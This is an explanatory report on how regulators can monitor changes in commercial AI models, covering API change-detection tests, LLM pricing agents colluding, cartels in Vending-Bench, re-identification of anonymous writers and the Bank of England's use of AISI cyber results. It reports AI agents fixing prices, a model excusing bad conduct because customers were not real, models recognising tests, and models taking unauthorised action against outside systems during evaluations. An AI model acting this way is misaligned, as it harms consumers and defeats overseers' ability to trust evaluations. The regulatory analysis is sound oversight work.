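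distance = (average match within January) + (average match within February) − 2 × (average match between January and February)

If two answers from the same month match at 40 per cent of positions on average, but answers from different months match at only 30 per cent, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating the split perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of these splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the model's answers have changed.

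To measure the test's power, the researchers asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, and compared their answers with those of compressed or watermarked copies. With an average of ten answers per passage, the test detected these changes with a median power of 77.4 per cent. After the researchers briefly trained one model further on computer code, the test also detected that change from its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time.

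Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published models, and some differed as much as a completely different model would. A single audit cost less than a dollar.

Newer methods are much cheaper. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some services report the highest of these. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and compared the average logarithm of each probability before and after a possible change. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, their measure is the mean difference across *n* tokens:

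*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The researchers estimated that checking one service every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, reported probabilities. Of the 37 changes they suspected, 34 were in models that anyone can download, which users might have expected to be the most stable. The researchers asked four of the companies what had changed, but two did not reply and two would not give details.

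*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need token probabilities. It uses requests for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two tokens, so that even a tiny change in the model alters which one it picks. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average service in the sample.

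A regulator may also want to know whether a bank's supplier is using the model it names. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test this by asking a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often. With five such questions, each asked 50 times, the test could tell apart 16 current models, including close relatives such as two versions of Claude. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But the test can also flag a supplier that has changed only the settings or standing instructions.

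A test can also miss a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to unofficial resellers of AI models and found several whose answers differed from the official ones. It warns that a reseller that passes may still be serving the wrong model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

All these methods show that a service has changed, but not that the model has become more capable. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.39).

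These tests are most useful for deciding when to test further. A regulator could run one every hour at almost no cost and start its 200 pension tasks as soon as the test indicated a change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the usual delay in noticing a silent update without such monitoring at between a day and several weeks, because customers tend to monitor error messages, which a changed model seldom produces. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the cause, although at the worst point they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

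The trigger would miss some kinds of capability jump. If someone releases better software for running an existing model, or discovers an ability the model always had, the model's answer to "x" stays the same. The regulator should therefore repeat its full set of tasks at regular intervals, and whenever a powerful new tool becomes popular.

### What regulators run now

UK regulators already use general-purpose models in their own work, but mostly to examine firms and websites. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. In June, DRCF (2026) published a review of how its four members use generative AI.

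The CMA has built an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would and records each step. It looks for practices such as drip pricing, in which a shop shows a low price and adds compulsory fees later. The agent's findings helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others.

The FCA ran a short pilot in which language models played different kinds of customers and looked for "sludge", or obstacles such as hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The models completed many audits quickly, but they sometimes misread web pages and needed careful instructions to give consistent results, so people still had to check their work. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to review documents and support supervision, with people making the decisions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*.

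Several of the four regulators also test AI tools before their staff use them. They give a tool a set of questions and source documents, compare its answers with reference answers, and pass or fail it on criteria such as accuracy. This closely resembles the monitoring programme described above. The regulators could use the same skills to test the chatbots the public uses, with different questions and on a regular timetable.

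*AI Live Testing* (FCA, 2025) describes a scheme in which the FCA's regulatory and technical staff work with firms as they introduce AI systems. Eight firms, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began the second round in April 2026. Retail Banker International reports that the firms' systems include investment guidance, payments by AI agents and money-laundering checks, and that real customers take part.

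Live testing should teach the FCA a lot about how banks control AI systems. But the FCA says it examines the firm's whole system, including the people who oversee it, rather than keeping "a narrow focus on the model itself". A firm that uses a model for investment guidance has no reason to test whether the model can also imitate a customer. The timetable is also slow for detection, because the FCA will not publish its evaluation of the second round until early 2027.

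The Bank of England's monitoring also relies largely on what firms and experts tell it. The main sources listed in its *Financial Stability in Focus* are the Bank's survey of firms, a consortium of AI experts, and information from markets and supervisors.

Central banks have begun one project that studies models directly. In *Project Logos*, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are building a simulated financial market. AI agents based on language models will manage investment portfolios in it. The institutions will compare the agents' decisions with those of simpler programs that follow fixed rules, to learn how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints.

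The central banks are concerned that many investment firms may rely on the same few models. If those models all react to bad news by selling the same shares, prices could fall much further than they would if investors disagreed. According to its poster, the project will study what causes such correlated behaviour, whether it grows under stress, and how it might be changed. This differs from the experiments on collusion that concern competition authorities, because agents can all sell at once without any agreement.

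Unlike monitoring real markets, a simulation allows officials to study a dangerous reaction before anyone loses money. If the central banks ran the same simulated market with each new model, they could find out whether an update had made the agents more alike. They have not announced plans to do so, and the project had published no results by June. Its findings may depend heavily on the instructions researchers give the agents, which could differ from those investment firms use.

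### What ordinary access cannot reveal

Safeguards can hide an ability from a regulator that buys the same service as other customers. Developers can avoid this problem by testing versions without safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall note that some of the dangerous-capability results Anthropic publishes come from such versions, which customers cannot buy.

The regulator should at least count refusals separately from failures. If a model refuses 90 of 100 fraud tasks and succeeds at 8 of the other 10, a single score of 8 per cent would make it look weak when it may be very good at fraud. The regulator could not assume that the true success rate is 80 per cent either, because the ten tasks the model accepted may have been the easiest.

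Weak elicitation has a similar effect, because the harness alone can greatly change a score, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's benchmark show. The regulator can reduce this problem by using the best publicly available harness as well as a simple one, but its result will still be a minimum, because someone else may get a higher score.

A regulator with ordinary access cannot test a model that is not on sale. Even an excellent monitoring programme could not have tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and would have had to start with Fable 5 in June. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

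Developers' terms of service can be another obstacle. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking, either directly or through rules against using the service to compete with them. The competition rules would probably not stop a regulator, but Cohere, a Canadian developer, bans access for benchmarking in general. The regulator could ask for permission, but the developer would then know about the tests and might be able to identify the account. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. This could protect a university that tested models for a regulator, although it might have to notify the developer within a fixed period.

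### Cost and staff

Testing the models is cheap if the tasks are short. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Miao and colleagues. If a pension task uses 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, one run costs about 2.2 cents. Running 200 tasks five times each would cost $22, and doing so every week for ten models at similar prices would cost about $11,000 a year.

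Tasks for agents are much more expensive, because the model may read and write for hours. An attempt that used a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $3. Running 200 such tasks on ten models once a week would then cost about $312,000 a year. A regulator could save most of that by running the agent tasks only after a release or an alarm. In an earlier attempt at continuous monitoring, a researcher tested five models four times a day and gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A regulator could easily afford that, but volunteers may not keep paying it, so the regulator should not depend on them.

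Staff time is likely to be the largest expense. DRCF found that developing test materials and reference answers took a lot of time even for the regulators' internal tools. If an experienced adviser needs four hours to write and check each task, 200 tasks would take 800 hours, or about half a working year. The 2,300 tasks needed to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take one person more than five years. For such rare abilities, writing a few hundred tasks and accepting that they will detect only larger changes would be more practical.

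Ten models would produce 10,000 answers a week, too many for people to mark. Another AI model could mark them first, and an adviser could check one in twenty, which would take 25 hours a week at three minutes per answer. The regulator would have to keep the marking model fixed, because a stricter or more generous marker would make every chatbot appear to have changed at once. If the developer withdrew the marking model, staff would need to re-mark a sample of old answers with its replacement.

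A small regulator would struggle to find people who understand statistics, AI agents and its own sector, but regulators could share much of the work. For example, one technical team could manage the accounts and harnesses and run the statistical tests for all four members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), while each regulator wrote its own tasks and supplied experts to read the model's answers.

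## Collusion and re-identification: capabilities that concern competition and data regulators

A regulator needs its own test tasks partly because nobody else may be testing for the abilities that matter to it. Developers' safety tests concentrate on catastrophes. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model could pose no more of these risks than its predecessor and still be much better at keeping shop prices high, which would concern a competition authority, or at working out who wrote an anonymous post, which would concern a data protection authority.

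### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Two shops can keep their prices high without ever speaking to each other, as long as each expects the other to match any price cut. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this in a standard economic model. Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit to supply. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells this many units in each period:

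*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

Firm 1 sells more if it lowers its price or if its rival raises its own. The 1 in the denominator represents the customer's option of buying from neither firm.

If each firm chose the best price for itself, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47, the competitive price, and earn about 22 each per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.65, that firm earns about 41 in that period, mostly at its rival's expense. But if both then charge 1.47 for even one period, it earns 22, and its total for the two periods is about 63 instead of about 67. A firm that expects this response earns more by keeping its price at 1.92, and economists call this behavior tacit collusion.

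Fish and her colleagues gave the pricing decisions to two agents based on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or revealed that their rival was a computer.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, averaging 1.69 with the second set and substantially more with the first, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. A shop owner could easily choose one wording over the other without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

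The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one, the agent set higher prices.

Before pairing the agents, Fish and colleagues ran a simple test of ability by asking five models to set prices for a firm with no competitor. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, while the other four models, including GPT-3.5, never found it. A competition authority that had run this test in 2023 would have seen a clear jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Keeping prices high against a rival also depends partly on behaviour, so an authority would need to test both ability and behaviour.

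### Newer models and different sellers

When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put cheap models from four developers into a similar market with four sellers, and measured collusion with an index based on profits:

Δ = (*π* − *π*_N) / (*π*_M − *π*_N)

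Here *π* is the average profit per firm, *π*_N is the profit at the competitive price and *π*_M is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. The GPT-5.2 agents earned an average profit of 27.19, compared with 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, which gives an index of 0.43.

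When all four of Lee's sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT agents gained nothing, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. If a software supplier switched its pricing tool from the DeepSeek model to the Claude one, customers of shops using the tool might therefore pay more, even though no shop had changed its instructions.

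Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. A market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market, but markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive. Gemini started with the highest prices, and the Claude and DeepSeek agents then charged a few cents less and earned more. An authority that punished only the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that gained most.

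The way a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced agents of the same kind. Competition authorities therefore need to examine the set-up as well as the model and its instructions.

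Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results in experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that such an instruction pushed prices about 29 per cent below the competitive level, almost down to cost. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion. The firms in that experiment chose quantities rather than prices, which may explain the difference. A shop that gives its agent such an instruction should still check how the agent behaves.

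### Price cartels in Vending-Bench

The agents in these experiments could respond only to prices. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a model runs a vending machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can make explicit deals.

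AI models have often formed cartels in business simulations. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later model still joined cartels, but less often. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so this is only moderate evidence of a difference. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and GPT-5.5 never accepted.

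*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could complain to a simulated management, which never intervened.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports another reversal in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, raised and rejected the idea about thirty times in its reasoning and never took part. It also earned less than Opus 5 when running a business on its own. A competition authority that relied on results for Opus 5 would have wrongly expected Opus 5.5 to collude, and the next version could behave differently again.

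### Why the law looks for an agreement

EU competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, and the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Neither stops a firm from considering its rival's likely response when it sets a price. Avoiding a price war can be a sensible business decision, and a court could hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

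If two shops independently adopted pricing agents that behaved like those in the GPT-4 experiment, their customers would pay more, but the owners probably would not have broken these laws and might not even know what was happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

In the Vending-Bench cartels, the emails proposing a minimum price are good evidence of an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set their prices. The Commission compares an algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction.

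US officials take a similar view. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department's 2024 guidance for prosecutors suggests asking whether a company assesses the antitrust risk of new technology when introducing it. A company could do this carefully and still miss a change that a developer makes months later to the model behind the company's pricing tool.

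### Looking for collusion in market prices

Authorities also use screens, which are statistical tests for suspicious price patterns, to look for collusion. One common screen uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of prices divided by their average. Cartels tend to keep prices high and steady, so a fall in this figure together with a rise in the average price deserves attention. In an American bid-rigging case involving frozen fish, the average price fell by about 16 per cent and the standard deviation more than tripled after the conspiracy collapsed.

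A screen for unusually steady prices could miss AI agents that keep prices above cost. In Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, some agents repeatedly set a high price and then briefly undercut it. Prices stayed above cost but varied a lot.

Another screen flags sudden price rises that costs do not explain. Suppose an authority tracks the price of a tin of paint in 90 towns, each with two hardware shops, and finds that the average rose by almost 6p in March. The manufacturers may have raised their wholesale prices, or the shops' pricing assistants may have started running on a new model. The authority cannot tell which from the price data alone, because it cannot observe every shop's costs.

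If the regulator knew which shops used the assistant and when the model changed, it could compare prices across the towns. In this invented example, the price rose by 4p in the 30 towns where neither shop used the assistant, by 4p in the 30 where one did, and by 9p in the 30 where both did. A cost increase that affected every shop would explain a 4p rise, but not the extra 5p in the towns where both shops used the assistant. If prices in those towns had moved in step with the others until the week of the upgrade and then begun to diverge, the regulator would have good reason to suspect the new model.

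A similar pattern appeared at German petrol stations with older pricing software. Lee recounts that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. The researchers had no list of adoption dates, so they estimated them from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Estimating the date of a model upgrade would be harder, because a shop may change its prices just as often after the upgrade as before.

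Shops and their software suppliers could record the model version used to set each price at little cost, and a competition authority could then demand these records in a market study.

A laboratory test would give an earlier warning. The competition authority could run the same simulated market with each new model and track Δ, much as central banks plan to simulate investment in Project Logos. It should vary the instructions and set-ups, and include markets where the sellers use different models. It could run these tests as an ordinary customer. At the list prices Lee gives, the four models' output for all 176,000 pricing decisions in the main experiment would cost about $36, excluding input. A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs more, between $104 and $810 per run for the three models whose costs Andon Labs reports.

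### When a better model makes data personal

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if no one can identify the person it describes by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether they can depends on the cost and time required, and recital 26 says to consider "the available technology at the time of the processing and technological developments".

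Suppose a hospital publishes 10,000 patients' accounts of their treatment after removing names, dates and addresses. A skilled investigator who spent a day trying to identify one patient from small details in the text would usually fail, so the hospital reasonably treats the accounts as anonymous. Three years later, a general-purpose model usually succeeds in a few minutes for a couple of dollars. The accounts are now probably personal data, even though the text is the same, and whoever holds them needs a legal basis to keep using them.

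Under EU case law, whether data is personal depends partly on who holds it. In the 2016 *Breyer* case, the Court of Justice held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. In a 2025 case involving the EU's Single Resolution Board, the court confirmed that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Cheap general-purpose models weaken this distinction, because an organisation without the key may be able to identify people from the text itself.

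### From guessing attributes to naming people

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could infer personal details people had not meant to reveal. They gave nine models the same comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age, income and occupation. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model.

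A few correct guesses can narrow the search quickly. In a city of 500,000 people, perhaps 10,000 are 41 years old and half of those are women. If one in a thousand of these women is a dentist, only about five people fit the description.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous material from users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and from people whom Anthropic had interviewed about AI. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would have taken a dedicated human investigator hours.

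They also tested whether models could match people between two collections of text without searching the internet. They built three datasets with known matches. One linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, another matched users across Reddit film communities, and the third split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part.

The study measured precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the system finds. At 90 per cent precision, the best result was 68 per cent recall, while the best method without a language model found almost no true matches. If 1,000 people had a true match, a system with this performance would propose about 756 matches, 680 right and 76 wrong. Someone wrongly matched could be blamed for a stranger's posts.

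A data protection authority could measure a jump in re-identification ability by running each new model on the same kind of test and comparing recall at a fixed precision. It should keep the number of candidates constant, because finding one person among a million is much harder than among a thousand. Volunteers could supply private text. A university could run the test for the authority, and a developer could run it on a version of the model without safeguards before release. Recording the cost and time per person would make the results relevant to the legal test.

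Official guidance already allows for improving technology. In 2014, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations not to treat anonymisation as a one-off exercise and to reassess the risks regularly. The UK Information Commissioner's Office also advises reviewing the risk over time. Its 2025 guidance recommends testing whether data could be re-identified by a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with ordinary resources such as the internet but no specialist skills. That person can now use a general-purpose model, so an organisation that last applied the test before such models became good at identification should apply it again. Organisations have to work out for themselves when that happened. Published results showing how well each major model identifies people would make this much easier.

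### Do the experiments overstate the risk?

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge about their own setting. Real shops face new competitors, changing costs, and customers who compare prices, and their managers can overrule an agent. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and a large retailer may choose differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation does not prove how the model would behave in a live business.

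Models may also detect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sometimes justified bad conduct on the grounds that its customers were not real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports the company's finding that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. A model may collude more than it would in a real shop if it detects that nobody will be hurt, or less if it detects signs that its honesty is being tested.

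These are good reasons not to predict real prices from Δ, but evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software can raise margins in real markets too. The experiments with agents that cannot communicate may understate the risk, since some models in Vending-Bench use email to fix prices when they can.

The re-identification datasets have a different weakness, which is that they tend to cover people who have left evidence of their identity, because researchers need to know the right answers. Someone who once linked a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn profile probably made little effort to stay anonymous. Matching two halves of one person's Reddit history is also easier than matching a patient's account of an illness to a professional profile. Recall would probably be much lower for people who write little or take care to reveal nothing.

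However, the first part of the study by Lermen and colleagues included people from real interviews. An organisation can also have a legal problem without exposing most of its patients. If a model could identify even 2 per cent of the 10,000 patients in the hospital example, 200 people would lose their anonymity. The hospital also cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and later models may be able to identify patients in them whom today's models cannot.

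The tests detect change more reliably than they estimate harm. If the simulated market or the set of volunteers stays the same, its flaws affect the old model and the new one in much the same way, unless the new one has learned to recognise the test. A rise in Δ from 0.2 to 0.7, or in recall from 5 to 60 per cent, would be a strong reason to check shops' prices or published datasets right away, even though it would not measure how many people had been overcharged or identified.

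## Using the tests of AI institutes and developers

A regulator that doesn't test models itself can still learn from other people's tests. Governments have set up AI institutes to examine the most advanced models, and developers publish results for the models they sell. But these testers rarely design their tests for a particular industry. They may report, for example, that a model broke into a practice network, and a bank supervisor then has to work out what that means for payments.

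In July 2026, the Bank of England used test results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to assess the risk to banks. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains how it did this.

### How AISI measures cyber ability

AISI gives models security tasks and records how long a human expert would need for each. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI uses these times to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 80 per cent reliability should succeed at about four in five of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

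METR, the non-profit that made this measure popular, fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's results:

Pr(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. Its time horizon is therefore four hours at 50 per cent reliability and one hour at 80 per cent. The Bank gives METR's estimate for general software tasks at 50 per cent reliability (16 hours for the latest models) and AISI's for cyber tasks at 80 per cent, so the two are not directly comparable.

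A supervisor also has to consider how reliable a model must be for a given use. A criminal who can attack hundreds of companies may be satisfied with a success rate of 5 per cent, but a bank that lets a model repair its payment software needs much more than 80 per cent.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend.

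The measure may soon stop working for the best models. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a meaningful time horizon. If the published figure stopped rising, a supervisor would have to check whether models had stopped improving or AISI had run out of difficult tasks.

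AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. A model has to plan and carry out an attack over many steps. The Bank reports that recent models completed both of AISI's harder ranges, which no earlier model had done. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network.

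In the most striking result, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a reverse-engineering challenge, which involves working out how a program functions without its source code. A human expert took about 12 hours, so the model was about 70 times faster, though only on this one task.

Mythos gained its cyber ability through general improvements, and The Decoder reports that AISI sees this increasingly often. General improvements could also produce other abilities, so a large rise in AISI's cyber test results is a good reason for the FCA or a medical regulator to run its own tests, even if it has no interest in hacking.

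### From a practice network to a bank

The Bank did not conclude from these tests that the models could break into a bank. AISI's practice networks had no active defenders, meaning people or software that detect an intruder and respond, so a real bank is harder to attack. But AISI also noted several reasons why its tests might understate the models' full capabilities, and a determined attacker might get more out of the models than AISI did.

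The Bank also considered a finding from METR, which concluded in May that AI agents inside leading developers plausibly had the means to start running without permission, but could not do so robustly. Although METR was not testing attacks on companies, the Bank took this as a sign that models still struggle to operate reliably and secretly in difficult conditions. It warned banks not to assume these limits would last.

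The Bank then added its own knowledge of the financial system. Banks share software and suppliers, so an attacker may be able to use one flaw against many of them. Finding flaws faster can also cause trouble without any attacker. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank has to check each flaw, find the affected systems, and test and install the repair. A hurried repair can stop payments. AISI could not have discovered this risk by testing models, and identifying it may be the most useful part of the Bank's analysis.

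The Bank expected the outcome to depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get them, and how quickly firms adapt. It set out three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models and attackers | Financial firms | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attack abilities do not improve or spread rapidly | Find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant repairs and more dependence on a few AI developers |
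| Alternative | Models improve, but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own | Large firms adapt, but many smaller firms and suppliers do not | A failure at a shared supplier disrupts several firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve rapidly and attackers soon get them | Adapt too slowly | Unfixed flaws pile up and an attack disrupts the whole system |

AISI's results help mainly with the first of these questions. The Bank needs its own supervisors to tell it how quickly firms are adapting. The Bank calls the scenarios indicative and gives no probabilities. It could make them more useful by deciding in advance which test results would change its plans. For example, if a model completed a range with active defenders, the Bank could bring forward its examinations of the most exposed firms.

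AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 in April. The Bank finalised this part of its report on 26 June, but it had already warned firms in a joint statement with the FCA and the Treasury on 15 May. AISI also took part in a meeting with financial firms and the authorities that month, according to *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), which answered questions from the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee.

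Bailey wrote that the Bank had focused on these developments "since the release of Anthropic's Mythos model". AISI had already estimated internally in February that progress was accelerating, but there is no public evidence that the Bank received the estimate at the time. The Bank would not have learned about Mythos from the estimate, but it would have had a good reason to start preparing two months earlier.

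### From scenarios to stress tests

The Bank of England published its next *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 stress test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. The Bank also planned a December exercise to see how the authorities would coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once. These plans went further than the Bank had in July, when it described what might happen.

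The November report also discussed at length a different risk from AI, the money that companies are borrowing to build it. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) focuses on the Bank's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. This borrowing is an important concern for a central bank, but the Bank can monitor it without AISI's tests.

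A stress test can show whether a bank can restore its payments after an attack, but not what the newest model can do. Its scenario can also become outdated. If the time horizon kept growing at AISI's February rate, a scenario based on the models of July 2026 would understate the time horizon almost sixfold by July 2027. The Bank should therefore update the scenario with AISI's latest results shortly before the test begins.

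The Bank is also updating CBEST, a scheme for testing firms' security using intelligence about real attackers. This could help fill the main gap in AISI's results. If security testers used the latest models against a copy of a bank's defended network, the Bank would learn how much the defenders reduce the models' success. A copy would be much safer than the real network. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems.

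Private testers publish useful results too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. A bank supervisor would want to know whether the easy challenges resemble the old, neglected systems that some small firms still use. If they do, the largest improvement would matter most to the firms with the fewest security staff.

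### What the institutes can share

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up without an Act of Parliament, so it has no legal power of its own to make a developer hand over a model and relies on cooperation. In May, for example, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

The government has kept this voluntary approach. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He did not announce any new duty for developers to let AISI test their models.

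AISI's warnings can reach ministers quickly. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham based his remarks on a letter in which AISI said current safety techniques "have significant limitations". The government published the letter the same day. But the letter was about controlling AI in general, so it would not help the FCA decide whether chatbots had become better at pension advice.

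Confidentiality can prevent sector regulators from getting the detail they need. When AISI first described its methods in 2024, it planned to publish only some of its results, withholding commercially sensitive information and anything that could threaten national security. AISI can discuss more in private, but developers may be less willing to let it test their models if they expect the results to reach a regulator.

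Information may also be slow to pass from regulators to AISI. UK law restricts what the Bank of England and the FCA can do with confidential information from the firms they supervise. If a bank discovered that a model could get past its fraud checks, AISI would want to know how, but the Bank of England would need a legal basis for telling it.

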